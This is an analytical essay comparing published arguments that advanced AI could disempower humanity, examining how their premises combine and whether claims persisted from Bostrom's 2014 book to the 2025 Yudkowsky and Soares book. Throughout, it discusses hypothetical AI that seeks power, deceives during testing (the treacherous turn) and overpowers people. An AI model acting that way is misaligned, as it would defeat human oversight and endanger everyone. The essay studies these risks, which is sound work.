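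Kendiukhov (2025), in *The statement "IABIED" is true*, argues that the title claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would hold even if more than 95% of the book's specific arguments were wrong, because humanity has to solve many hard, independent problems at the same time. One unsolved problem could be enough to kill everyone, but the book also has premises that are jointly needed, including that the AI's goals would leave no place for people and that it would be able to win. If there were twenty arguments, five for each of four such premises, and nineteen failed, the remaining argument would support one premise and the other three would be unsupported.

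A single premise can legitimately contain alternatives. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), published by MIRI, Bensinger argues that an AI able to do science could quickly outperform people because it would have many possible advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, and any one of them would suffice. A critic who rules out one advantage has not refuted the premise. But all the advantages support this same premise, so listing more of them does not support the premise about the AI's goals.

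Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that a measure against one of several alternative routes may make another worse. Some risks are a reason to restrict powerful models to governments or trusted groups, but the risk that a few people gain too much power is a reason to spread access widely. An estimate of the first kind of risk that assumes tight restrictions should not be added to an estimate of the risk of concentrated power that assumes wide access, because the two assumptions can't both be true.

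### Published arrangements

In 2024 the philosopher Leonard Dung published an argument whose premises form a chain:

1. By 2100, humanity is capable of building AI that is capable of permanently disempowering it.
2. If so, somebody will build such AI by 2100.
3. If so, some of that AI will be misaligned.
4. If so, some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity.
5. If so, humanity will be permanently disempowered by 2100.

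The conclusion is that humanity will be permanently disempowered by 2100. Because the argument is valid, the conclusion is at least as probable as all five premises being true together. Dung expects its probability to be higher than that, mainly because someone might deliberately build an AI to disempower humanity, whether as terrorism, for fun or in the hope of ruling everyone else.

Dung defines "capable" so that an AI capable of disempowering humanity would succeed if it tried. This makes the last premise nearly true by definition, except that the AI might succeed only after the deadline. He counts only the other four premises as substantive. A reader who automatically gave each premise 80% and multiplied would get 33% from all five and 41% from the four. The definition also means that anyone who shares titotal's doubt and thinks people could defeat a rogue AI has to reject premise 1,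 even though that premise looks at first like a forecast about technology.

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) use only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They focus more on four ways these premises could be false. The first premise is false if the science proves too hard or if humanity bans the research. The second is false if powerful AIs have goals that lead them to spare people, or if people can reliably detect and disable any that lack such goals. Each is a "survival story", and humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. They note that denying any premise of Dung's argument would also produce a survival story.

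They estimate the danger by multiplying the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. Someone who gives each story a 50% chance gets a 6.25% probability of destruction. A pessimist who gives each story 10% gets about 66%, and an optimist who gives each 90% gets 0.01%. The pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's, but they mistakenly say that the optimist considers survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does. The optimist's probability of survival is 99.99% and the pessimist's is about 34%, so the optimist considers survival only about three times as likely.

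The number of stories affects the result in the same way as the number of premises. If each story has even odds, combining the four into two would raise the probability of destruction from 6.25% to 25%, and adding a fifth would lower it to about 3%. The 6.25% figure is therefore poor support for Cappelen and colleagues' claim that the risk is at least 5%. Their two-step argument is better. If there is at least a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI arrives, then estimating the risk at below 5% requires at least 75% confidence that people would survive it.

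They also describe the obstacles to the four stories as "structurally independent", though they later say that some obstacles to alignment and to oversight overlap. AIs in conflict with people over resources, for instance, will be harder to align and to control. The calculation can allow for this overlap because it uses conditional probabilities, but a reader who assesses each story separately will underestimate the risk.

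Cappelen and colleagues hope that their arrangement will shift the burden of proof to optimists, who would have to explain how humanity survives. But a person can reasonably doubt that AI will destroy humanity without knowing how humanity will survive, just as they can doubt that a horse will win a race without knowing which other horse will. The stories can help check whether someone's confidence in survival has any basis, but anyone who claims that AI will destroy humanity still has to support both premises.

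*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) outlines the case for existential risk from AI as three main claims, all of which are needed. The first is that any given superhuman AI system is likely to be goal-directed. The second is that, if it is, it will probably aim for an outcome about as bad as an empty universe. The third is that if most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad.

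Grace supports these claims in different ways. She gives three reasons to expect goal-directed AI: it would be valuable, training might produce it by accident, and systems with some goals might make themselves more consistent in pursuing them. For the last main claim, she says at least one of two things must be true: superhuman AI would destroy humanity quickly, or it would gain control gradually. A critic who refutes the fast scenario still has to address the slow one.

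Grace then raises the problem that the three reasons may not independently support the same premise, because they may concern different kinds of goal-directedness. Companies might want an AI that behaves like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, without wanting one that would seize every resource on Earth to do it. Only an AI close to the second kind is dangerous in the way the next claim requires. Reasons that seem to support one premise may therefore support several weaker ones.

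*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, from AI Impacts, has no shared conclusion line. Each argument is meant to be a separate line of reasoning. According to a footnote, the arguments are often not about independent scenarios and do not always use independent evidence. The same footnote includes the caveat that "line of reasoning" is a vague idea, so readers may disagree about which arguments are the same.

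| Arrangement | Main claims | How they support the conclusion | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Six premises | All needed | To 2070 |
| Dung | Five premises | All needed, each starting where the last ends | To 2100 |
| Cappelen and colleagues | Two premises | Both needed, with two ways to deny each | A few thousand years |
| Grace | Three claims | All needed, with reasons or alternatives under each | None given |
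| AI Impacts | Ten arguments | Separate, but with overlaps | None given |

### One argument or two?

Counting all ten AI Impacts arguments as independent routes to catastrophe, at 5% each, would give a 40% chance of catastrophe. If they described only two independent routes, also at 5% each, the chance would be just under 10%.

An analyst can begin by asking whether the outcomes come about in different ways. In the argument about competent non-aligned agents, AIs pursue their own goals and gain the power to achieve them. The "catastrophic tools" argument is that AI will speed up the development of other dangerous technologies and make them available to more people. Somebody could release an engineered disease even if every AI did exactly what its user wanted. These routes differ, so a reader should estimate both, allowing for what they share, such as fast progress in AI.

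The "second species" argument describes much the same outcome as the one about competent agents, but its evidence is humanity's dominance over other animals, from which it concludes that a more capable AI would dominate humans. One of the listed counterarguments is that people dominate because they pass on knowledge through culture, not because each person is so clever. If that is right, the analogy is much weaker, but a critic still has to explain why competent AIs with bad goals would fail to gain power. Since both arguments support the same route, the second can make a reader more confident in the probability of that route, but adding a further probability for it would be double counting.

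The argument from expert opinion needs the most care. AI Impacts reports that the median members of several expert groups often put the chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment at roughly 0.4% to 5%. These opinions don't describe a route to catastrophe, and they may not be separate evidence either, since many of the experts have presumably read the other nine arguments. If the experts believe the danger is real because they accept the argument about competent agents, a flaw in that argument also weakens their opinion as evidence.

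The number of premises also depends on how finely the analyst divides the claims. In a one-page summary, "AI systems more capable than people will take control" can stand as a single claim. A critic may need to separate a quick takeover by one system from a gradual loss of control to many, because a warning sign that comes too late in the first case could come in time in the second. An analyst can keep both levels of detail by writing the general claim as a numbered line, listing the alternatives beneath it as (a) and (b), and stating whether the line needs both or only one.

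## When two texts make the same claim

An analyst who has premise sets for two texts still has to decide which premises match, which is hard because authors seldom repeat each other's sentences. On page 116 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that the outcome "could easily be one in which humanity quickly becomes extinct". Eleven years later, Yudkowsky and Soares write that everyone will die. Readers who agree completely about what each book says may still disagree about whether these are the same claim, and so about whether to report that the claim persisted or that the newer book replaced it.

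There is no agreed matching rule for deciding whether premises from two texts make the same claim. An analyst could require that the premises merely share a topic, that they play the same role in the argument, that one entails the other, or that they have the same content, in the same terms and at the same strength.

### Four rules and how they fail

Matching by topic is the loosest rule, and it can match a claim with something that isn't a claim. The description of Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast interview with Soares, includes the question of whether people can predict the behaviour of entities that are "grown" rather than "crafted". Line 1 of the premise set for the 2025 book is on the same topic. But somebody who thinks the answer is yes could also ask the question.

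A topic is also hard to identify when writers use the same word in different senses. Carlsmith found people using "AGI" to mean AI as capable as a human, AI that can learn as a human does, a particular way of building systems, and sometimes just "the big AI thing". Two authors who both write that AGI is coming may be predicting quite different systems.

The phrase "default outcome" causes similar trouble. Bostrom calls existential catastrophe "a plausible default outcome" of creating superintelligence, meaning that it may happen once somebody has built one. MIRI's *The Problem* calls human extinction "the default outcome" if governments don't halt development, which includes the further claim that somebody will build a superintelligence. A person who thought superintelligence was beyond human engineers could accept Bostrom's claim and reject MIRI's.

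Matching by role is somewhat stricter, because two premises must play the same role in their arguments. But different claims can play the same role. "The boiler has lost pressure" and "the pump has failed" both explain why radiators are cold, but they are different faults that need different repairs.

The premise set for Bostrom's book left out an example on page 116. He says it is "technically a lot easier" to build a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the digits of pi than one that values human welfare. He concludes that, without a special effort, the first superintelligence may have some such goal. This fills much of the gap between the orthogonality thesis and line 3 of the premise set, and it should be a separate line there. The 2025 book gives a different reason to expect bad goals, which is that builders can't choose what training produces. Both reasons support the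 same claim, but a dependable way to train an AI to value human welfare would refute the 2025 reason, while Bostrom's could still be true because the pi machine might remain easier to build.

Under the entailment rule, two premises match if one can't be true unless the other is. "Everyone will die" entails "everyone could die", so the sentences from 2014 and 2025 match. The reverse entailment doesn't hold, so a critic who showed that extinction was possible but unlikely would refute only the 2025 claim. Refuting Bostrom's claim as well would require showing that extinction was impossible.

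A general claim and a special case of it can also match under this rule. In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, Bensinger quotes Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence, then says his own argument needs a stronger claim. He calls it "catastrophic" instrumental convergence, on which a wide variety of goals favour killing all humans if the opportunity arises. An AI that made backup copies of itself would be an example of instrumental convergence without threatening anybody. Bensinger's claim entails that many goals favour some of the same strategies, but this general claim doesn't entail his. An analyst who recorded both as a single premise called "instrumental convergence" would lose the stronger claim that Bensinger's argument needs.

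The strictest rule, which requires the same content, terms and strength, avoids these mistakes but leads to others. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, a university web page with an excerpt from his 2014 book, describes the treacherous turn almost as the book does. In the book, the AI "strikes, forms a singleton, and begins directly to optimize the world", but the excerpt leaves out the singleton, meaning an agent with no serious rivals. The omission changes the meaning slightly, because several AIs sharing power would fit the excerpt but not the book. An analyst following the strict rule would have to record two claims, but nobody would take the difference as evidence that Bostrom had changed his mind.

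The wording of a claim also doesn't always show how confident its author is. Carlsmith's third premise is that it "will be much harder" to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways, with no "may" or "probably". But in 2021 he gave it a 40% probability, so he thought it more likely false than true. Comparing the wording alone would make his premise seem as strong as claims Yudkowsky flatly asserts.

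### Five claims in four texts

A worked example shows how much these rules matter. It uses five sentences a reader might expect in any argument for AI catastrophe.

1. People can build AI that far exceeds human ability in practically every field.
2. By default, such an AI will not have the goals people would want it to have.
3. Most goals would give such an AI a reason to take power.
4. Such an AI could overpower humanity.
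5. People would get no second try after the first failure with such an AI.

"Could" in claim 4 means that there is a real chance the AI would be able to do it.

The comparison starts with the same text boundary used for the premise sets in earlier sections. For the two books, it also includes the claim that somebody may build a superintelligence, which those sections listed separately. For Carlsmith, it includes the six premises and the sections that explain and defend them, but not his introductory picture of intelligence and agency. An unstated claim counts only if the author says he is taking it for granted.

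"Argued" means the author gives reasons for the claim, and "asserted" means he states it without much support. "Weaker" means the text has a premise that plays the same role in the argument but claims less than the numbered sentence. The pointers for the 2025 book refer to lines of its premise set, not to pages. In that column, a line is "argued" if it follows from other lines and "asserted" if it doesn't, so "asserted" doesn't mean that Yudkowsky and Soares give no reasons. Any mistake in that premise set will also appear in the column.

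| Claim | *Superintelligence* (2014) | Carlsmith report (2021) | List of lethalities (2022) | *If Anyone Builds It* (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build it | Argued (chapter 2) | Weaker (section 2.1.1) | Argued (item 1) | Asserted (case for the treaty) |
| 2. Wrong goals by default | Weaker (p. 116) | Weaker (premise 3) | Argued (items 16–19) | Argued (line 4) |
| 3. Most goals favour power | Weaker (pp. 113–116) | Argued (section 4.2) | Assumed (point −3) | Weaker (line 5) |
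| 4. It could overpower humanity | Argued (p. 115, citing chapter 6) | Argued (section 6.3) | Argued (item 2) | Asserted (line 6) |
| 5. No second try | Absent | Weaker (sections 4.4.3 and 6.4) | Asserted (item 3) | Asserted (line 3) |

Several of these cells were close decisions. Carlsmith's systems only have to outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power. That makes them easier to build than a superintelligence, so his first premise falls short of claim 1. For claim 4, someone who thinks that even these systems might disempower everyone is committed to thinking that a superintelligence might, because a less capable machine is less likely to defeat humanity.

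On claim 3, Bostrom says that an "extremely wide range" of goals would lead a superintelligence to acquire resources without limit. But he says this of a singleton, which by definition faces no serious opposition, and he warns that it may not hold for an agent competing with others of similar power. In chapter 8 he adds that a superintelligence with a goal like calculating pi would have reason, "in many situations", to eliminate threats to itself. Neither statement amounts to "most goals", and even an extremely wide range of goals could be a minority of all possible goals.

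The cell for the 2025 book in the same row could easily have been different. Line 5 is that keeping people alive would not be part of the best way for the AI to get what it wanted. Like claim 3, it is the step from strange goals to dead humans, but it doesn't mention power. Barrett and colleagues include power-seeking in their version of the book's argument, so an analyst who started from that version would probably write "asserted".

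Carlsmith's view on claim 5 is close to a denial, which the table has no code for, so "weaker" understates the difference. He does say that trial and error leaves much less room for mistakes with these systems than with bridges or planes, and he compares them to an engineered virus that has escaped from a laboratory. But he also finds it plausible that AI systems will fail with escalating severity, for example by stealing money or seizing infrastructure, and that people will contain the damage. He gives premise 5 a probability of 40%, which leaves a 60% chance that humanity escapes permanent disempowerment even after misaligned systems have done about a trillion dollars of damage.

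### The same table under two rules

Under the loose rule, a text matches a numbered sentence if it contains a claim that plays the same role, so every code except "absent" counts. Under the strict rule, the author must be committed to the sentence itself, including its terms and its strength, so "argued", "asserted" and "assumed" count but "weaker" doesn't. A text that says more than the sentence still counts, because its author is committed to the sentence as well. A claim persists if all four texts match.

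Under the loose rule, claims 1 to 4 persist. Claim 5 is missing only from the 2014 text, so later writers seem to have added it. An analyst could fairly report that the argument has stayed much the same since *Superintelligence* but has gained a premise about having only one try.

Under the strict rule, only claim 4 persists. Claim 2 seems to enter the argument in 2022. Claim 3 appears in 2021 and 2022 but is gone by 2025. That would be a strange history for a thesis Bostrom was already defending in 2012. This pattern results from two decisions, one about "wide range" and the other about line 5.

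Requiring a match in all four texts also affects the result. Carlsmith deliberately set a low bar for capability in his report, and this alone removes claim 1 under the strict rule. If an analyst compared only the two books, claims 1 and 4 would both persist under that rule.

### Changing one choice at a time

Claim 2 combines two claims that Bensinger separates. The first is that an AI won't share human values if nobody tries to give it any. The second is that developers who do try will fail to give an early system even goals good enough for safety. On page 116, Bostrom makes a hedged version of the first claim, about what may happen without a special effort, and explicitly leaves for later whether a deliberate effort could succeed. The list and the 2025 book include both claims, and Carlsmith's third premise, at 40%, is a weaker version of each. Splitting claim 2 therefore gives six claims,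 of which four persist loosely. The second claim now looks like a later addition, and it is the more important of the two for a company with a safety team.

Merging claims has the opposite effect. Barrett and colleagues put the AI's goals and its power-seeking under a single subclaim. If we likewise merge claims 2 and 3 into one claim, that the AI's goals would by default set it against people, three of the four remaining claims persist under the loose rule. Only claim 4 still persists under the strict rule, but it is now one claim in four instead of one in five or one in six.

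A different text boundary changes the result more. If all of *Superintelligence* counts, claim 5 appears in the preface, where Bostrom writes that "we will only get one chance", though he qualifies this with "it also looks like". His reason is that an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences. On page 120 he returns to the point and distinguishes benign failures, which he expects to happen many times, from malignant ones, which by definition involve an existential catastrophe and so can happen at most once. Claim 5 then no longer looks like an addition by later writers, and all five claims persist loosely.

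The wider boundary also includes Carlsmith's introduction, where he argues that the human brain is nowhere near any hard limit and that artificial agents could eventually differ dramatically from people in ability. This changes his cell for claim 1 from "weaker" to "argued", so claims 1 and 4 now persist under the strict rule.

A longer text also has more sentences that an analyst can misread. In a passage on MIRI's history, Yudkowsky and Soares recall that MIRI was the first organised group to say that superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point", and that shaping it to help humanity "might be technically difficult". They are reporting what their institute once said, and line 1 of their own argument is much stronger. An analyst who took the "might" as the book's view of alignment could wrongly mark claim 2 as weaker in 2025.

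The boundary can also be narrower, so that only each book's central argument counts. Claim 1 is then absent from both books, because neither the short argument in chapter 8 nor the title claim of the 2025 book needs it. Under the loose rule, this leaves only claims 2, 3 and 4.

Implicit premises matter mainly for claims 3 and 5. If unstated claims don't count, Yudkowsky's statement that he takes instrumental convergence for granted is no longer evidence for the claim, but two items in *AGI Ruin* still are. In item 23 he writes that an AI can't bring the coffee if it is dead, "for almost every kind of coffee", which covers most goals but is about survival, not power. In item 24 he mentions in passing that killing people and taking over the galaxies is "a convergent incentive", without saying for how many goals. The cell becomes "weaker", and neither total changes. An analyst who missed those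 two items would mark the claim absent and report that only three claims persist loosely.

Suppose instead that every premise an argument needs counts, whether or not the author mentions it. Bostrom answers the testing objection with the treacherous turn, and that answer needs something like claim 5. If people could switch off the released AI, correct it and start again, a misleading test would be a setback rather than a catastrophe. The 2014 cell for claim 5 therefore becomes "assumed", and all five claims persist loosely. The preface suggests that Bostrom did hold the premise, so the wider boundary and the more generous treatment of silence give the same result here. The wider boundary doesn't change the 2025 cell for claim 3, because an AI could kill everyone as a side effect without having any particular reason to take power.

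| Choice | Claims that persist, loose rule | Claims that persist, strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Starting choices | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Split claim 2 | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Merge claims 2 and 3 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Count the whole of each text | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Count only the central arguments of the two books | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Exclude all unstated claims | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Admit every premise an argument needs | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

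These counts show what happens when an analyst changes a stated choice. They don't measure how much of the 2014 argument survives, so "80% of the argument persists" would be a meaningless summary of the first row. The five sentences were chosen because they sound like the core of the case, not sampled, and this favours persistence. A sentence about one machine ruling alone would have failed in Carlsmith's report. The table also leaves out combinations that would result from changing two choices at once.

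Still, the matching rule makes the largest difference in this example. Moving from the loose rule to the strict one removes at least two claims in every row, while no other single change adds or removes more than one. A writer who reports that the argument has persisted or changed should therefore state the matching rule first.

### Breadth and content

Claim 4 passes the strict rule in every row, largely because of the word "could". In the table, "It could overpower humanity" means that there is some chance the AI would be able to, but the sentence can also mean that the AI would have the ability. Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim in item 2 of *AGI Ruin*, where he writes that a powerful enough system "will not find it difficult" to gain overwhelming capabilities. Line 6 of the 2025 premise set is equally firm. Bostrom says only that the first superintelligence "might well" get a decisive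 advantage, and Carlsmith doesn't think power-seeking systems would necessarily succeed.

| Wording | Texts committed to it |
|---|---|
| AI might do serious harm | All four, and many of their critics |
| A far superhuman AI might be able to overpower humanity | All four |
| A far superhuman AI would be able to overpower humanity | The list and the 2025 book |
| It would be able to do so by emailing DNA sequences to firms that make proteins | The list |

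The first wording is so hard to dispute that even Müller and Cannon accept it, which makes it nearly useless for comparing arguments. A biologist could test the most precise wording by investigating whether such firms check their orders and whether anyone could use proteins to build the tiny factories Yudkowsky describes. But refuting it would answer only one example from one text.

A precise detail can sometimes stay the same while the claim it illustrates changes. *Superintelligence* (2014) has a box on page 98 headed "The mail-ordered DNA scenario", and the same example was still in use in 2022. A reader who matched texts by their vivid examples would miss that the claim about whether the AI would win had changed from "might well" to "will not find it difficult".

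Logic alone does not determine where to stop between the extremes. For any two texts, an analyst can take a premise from each, join them with "or", and get a claim that both texts imply. For example, either simple goals are easier to build into an AI than humane ones, or nobody can choose what training produces. Bostrom is committed to this claim because he accepts the first half, and Yudkowsky and Soares are committed to it because they accept the second. The claim therefore persists from 2014 to 2025, although neither book contains it and nobody would bother to defend it. Joining premises with "and" has the opposite effect, because any claim with enough added detail will appear in only one text.

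The wording should therefore depend on what the comparison is for. A historian can record the broad claim together with its strength and its reason in each text. For claim 2, the worry that AI will have the wrong goals appears in all four texts, but its strength and the reasons for it change. In the 2014 version, the first superintelligence "may" have the wrong goal because simple goals are easier to build. The 2021 version is a 40% credence that avoiding unintended power-seeking will be much harder. The 2022 version is that there is no general method for putting chosen properties inside a system, and the 2025 version is that builders can't choose what their AI ends up wanting.

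A critic who wants to know whether an old objection still applies needs to check only whether the newer author is committed to the exact sentence that the objection would refute. Müller and Cannon's objection about reflecting on goals would refute the claim that a superintelligence can have goals that are deadly to humans. Lines 4 and 5 of the premise set for the 2025 book entail that claim, so if Müller and Cannon are right, the 2025 argument fails too. A critic who looked only for matching premises would conclude that the objection is out of date, because Müller and Cannon aimed it at the orthogonality thesis, which has no line in that premise set.

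## The dispute over whether the argument has changed

Around 2019, several researchers came to think that the people most worried about AI had changed their reasons. Tom Adamczewski made this case in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), while working at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. He attributes three features to the argument of *Superintelligence*: a focus on alignment as the source of the danger, the assumption that AI capability will make a discontinuous jump, and the conclusion that an existential catastrophe is likely.

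On his reading, the jump supports much of the rest of the argument. It explains how a single system could get far enough ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and why people could not solve alignment by trial and error. It also makes a treacherous turn easier to believe. One reader of his document explained that if AI improved gradually, some earlier, less capable system would presumably try to deceive people and fail.

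Adamczewski thought later writers had dropped some of these features. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Katja Grace kept the focus on alignment but left out the jump. They argued that unless people solve alignment before advanced AIs spread through the economy, human values will gradually lose their influence. Other writers had turned to risks that don't involve misalignment, such as misuse or war between great powers. Adamczewski found the newer arguments generally less detailed than the early ones.

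Ben Garfinkel, another Oxford researcher, had related doubts. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) is an interview with him about Bostrom's book, the "brain in a box" picture (in which one very capable system arrives abruptly) and what follows if progress is smooth instead. In a 2018 talk, he discussed a more modest argument, that AI will change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. He pointed out that this makes AI safety work important only if people can influence the long-term effects, which may not have been possible during the industrial revolution.

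Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, came back from a conference in January 2019 struck by how much people's reasons varied. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), he listed six arguments and said that a person could believe any one of them without the others:

1. **Maximisers.** A superintelligent AI will act as if it is maximising a utility function, and nobody can write one that captures human values.
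2. **Target loading.** Even if people knew exactly what they wanted, they don't know how to build an agent that tries to do it.
3. **Prosaic alignment.** AIs built without any new insight into intelligence come to dominate the economy, and companies that slow down to align theirs lose out to competitors.
4. **Human safety.** No human could hold absolute power for an astronomically long time and keep acceptable values.
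5. **Misuse and vulnerabilities.** AI that does what its users want could still invent terrible weapons or support a permanent dictatorship.
6. **Large impacts.** In the weak version, AI matters as much as the industrial revolution. In the strong version, it makes humans the second most intelligent species, so humans will probably lose control of the future.

Ngo attributed the first argument to Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and thought most of the others grew out of it. He warned that when a field keeps its conclusion but changes its reasons, its members may be reasoning towards what they already want to believe. He also gave a comparison in the field's favour, which he credited to the researcher Beth Barnes. Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, a worried person could have feared deliberate use, accidents, an unexpectedly large chain reaction or political instability, and the overall worry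 would have been reasonable. But that person could have had all four fears at once, so the comparison shows only that having many reasons is harmless, while Ngo's warning was about replacing them.

Someone who had taken part in the early discussions of AI safety objected that many of the supposedly new arguments were old ones that nobody had written up clearly. For example, part of the early interest in having a single AI in charge came from a fear that competition among many AIs would end badly. Ngo replied that the shifts he saw might have come from newcomers bringing new arguments, the original proponents changing their minds, or readers misunderstanding what those proponents had emphasised. He doubted that any one of these explained most of the shifts.

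Only the second explanation requires an analyst to find two conflicting texts by the same person. A reader of Adamczewski's document suggested a variant of the first, that people who feared misuse existed in 2010 but nobody counted them then as part of the AI safety community. In that case, the community's argument would have changed because its membership did, even if no member changed their mind.

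### Carlsmith's footnote and Ngo's later note

Carlsmith answers all three in a footnote. He says the argument's basic thrust, that powerful agents with bad objectives might disempower people, has stayed pretty constant. He sees drift "in some places" but doesn't regard a sudden or concentrated takeoff as essential to the argument.

On the same page, Carlsmith lists ways his report differs from other work. He puts less weight on rapid progress and a single dominant actor, avoids relying on utility functions, and tries to answer objections that critics had raised since machine learning became prominent. Adamczewski could cite each of these as evidence that the argument has changed. The two hardly disagree about what anyone wrote, but Carlsmith describes the argument more generally.

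Ngo moved in the same direction. In a note he added to *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, he says he now considers the first three arguments and the strong version of the sixth to be facets of one "second species" argument. He no longer thinks of the fourth as an AI safety problem. The six arguments are now three (the second species argument, misuse, and the weak version of the sixth), although nobody has rewritten the texts they came from.

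| Claim | *Superintelligence*, as Adamczewski reads it | Christiano and Grace, as he reports them | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI could take the future out of human hands | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People would fail to correct the problem in time | Yes, because a jump leaves no room for trial and error | Yes, unless they solve alignment before AIs are widespread | 40% likely, once misaligned AI has done about $1 trillion of damage |
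| AI capability will jump suddenly | Yes | Dropped | Not needed |
| Conclusion | Existential catastrophe is likely | Human values fade, which may or may not be existential | About 5% by 2070, later over 10% |

The table shows no change in the first row and a clear change in the third. Carlsmith and Adamczewski could both accept this table. The more interesting disagreement is about the second row, because anyone who drops the jump needs another reason why people won't fix the problem while AIs are still weak. Christiano's reason, as Ngo summarises it, is that anyone who slows down loses out to competitors and that the AIs' decisions become too complex for people to judge. One of Adamczewski's readers added that early systems might be misaligned and still useful enough for people to keep them. These premises need their own evidence, since steady AI progress would count against the older argument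 but not the newer one.

The arguments also depend on different gaps in capability. A decisive strategic advantage requires one AI to be far ahead of every other AI, but for a gradual loss of control it is enough that AIs in general are far ahead of people, even if the AIs are evenly matched with each other.

However, some of the drift comes from Adamczewski's restatement. Bostrom called existential catastrophe "a plausible default outcome", which is weaker than "likely". Another reader thought that many people who worried about the jump considered it less than 50% likely and were preparing for it as a serious risk. If the older argument needed only a real chance of a jump, writers who stopped predicting one have moved less far from that argument.

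*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that people were right to lose confidence in a sudden jump, but that many of Yudkowsky's 2008 arguments for one were not mistaken and can support a weaker conclusion about fast progress. On this account, the reasons lasted while the conclusion changed, which is the reverse of the pattern that worried Ngo.

### Did MIRI think human values were hard to specify?

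A dispute over who held a premise can be harder to settle when the people said to have held it are alive and deny it. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger should think alignment is easier than they once did, because of what OpenAI's language model GPT-4 could do.

Barnett said repeatedly that he was not accusing them of having expected AIs to misunderstand human values. He thought they had expected it to be hard to produce an explicit function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, and separately hard to get an AI to care about maximising that function. He thought GPT-4 came close to providing such a function, since people can ask it whether an outcome is good and usually get a sensible answer. Understanding alone wouldn't provide one, because an AI that understood human values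 might still lie about them or stay silent.

Yudkowsky replied to the accusation Barnett had said he was not making. He wrote that he had not thought at any point since 1996 that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what a human would give a thumbs-up. The complexity of human values mattered to him because it makes them harder to get into an AI's preferences. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful if the machine could work but don't solve the main problem. Barnett answered that Yudkowsky's reply misrepresented him.

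Soares came closer to understanding Barnett's view. He restated it several times, and Barnett accepted the last version, that values had turned out easier to extract from human data than Soares had thought. Soares said that the hard part was finding concepts an AI could safely optimise to the limit, and that good answers to ethical dilemmas don't provide them. Bensinger also understood the premise after further explanation, and then said he didn't think MIRI had ever considered it an important part of the problem.

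Barnett cites Arbital, an online reference site where Yudkowsky wrote about alignment. One passage distinguishes the orthogonality thesis from the further claim that making AI nice is hard because "niceness requires a lot of work to specify". Another describes a hypothetical function that takes a physical description of the universe and returns what people truly value, and says that having it "probably solves the whole problem". Barnett also cites a 2017 talk in which Soares discussed the Disney film *Fantasia*, where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional AI.

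Bensinger replied that the broom illustrates how hard it is to define even a small task so that maximising it has no serious side effects. A broom that understood English perfectly would raise the same problem. He and Soares also quoted the abstract of Soares's paper on value learning, according to which a machine clever enough to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them.

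Another version of that paper, *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), has a different abstract, without the sentence they quoted. It says that the machine will act as programmed, but that "the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor". This sounds much more like Barnett's reading. But the 2015 introduction already contains the idea in the missing sentence, so someone who compared only the abstracts would date it too late. Soares writes there that people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction don't conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent, and that a machine could likewise understand an intention without sharing it.

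The body of the 2015 paper contains evidence for both sides. Soares imagines a machine that learns values from labelled examples and asks its operators about doubtful cases. It might spend a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about differences in elevation, and ask whether brains matter only after the programmers had lost interest. He treats this as an open problem, and GPT-4's grasp of what people care about looks like real progress on it. A page later, he says that a system with a good enough model of humans may already have the information it needs, and that the difficulty would be designing it to use that information correctly. This is close to what he said in 2023.

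Dividing the premise into several versions shows where the disagreement is.

| Version of the premise | Did the three hold it? |
|---|---|
| A superintelligence would fail to understand what people value | No, as both sides agree |
| Writing out what people value by hand is difficult if not impossible | Yes, in Soares's 2015 paper |
| Producing a program that rates outcomes as well as an ordinary person would be hard | Probably, though the texts seldom set that standard |
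| Having such a program would remove much of the difficulty of alignment | Disputed |
| An AI could understand people's values without caring about them | Yes, in Soares's 2015 paper |

Barnett's conclusion needs both the third and the fourth versions, but his evidence is better for the third. The best evidence for the fourth is the Arbital passage about solving the whole problem. That passage describes a function that starts from pure physics and returns "our true intended notion of value V in all its glory", whereas GPT-4 judges descriptions in ordinary language, about as well as an average person does. Barnett acknowledged that Yudkowsky may have been asking for something far beyond human performance, but he thought people could survive AGI without it.

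A passage written before about 2020 could settle the dispute if it described what would follow from having a program with merely ordinary moral judgment. Records of how much of MIRI's research effort went into specifying values would also help. What the three said in 2023 is weaker evidence, but their accounts are consistent with each other. Bensinger recalled that in 2014 MIRI's staff used "value specification" for a "smallish but nontrivial" part of the problem. Soares estimated that all the work of choosing a goal for an AI made up less than 20% of the problem.

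On that account, they should still have updated a little. Suppose success requires both a good specification, which has a 50% chance, and an AI that cares about it, which has a 10% chance. The chance of success is then 5%. If GPT-4 solves the specification problem completely, the chance of success doubles to 10%, but the chance of failure only falls from 95% to 90%. Barnett could call this a large update, while Bensinger could say his view had hardly changed.

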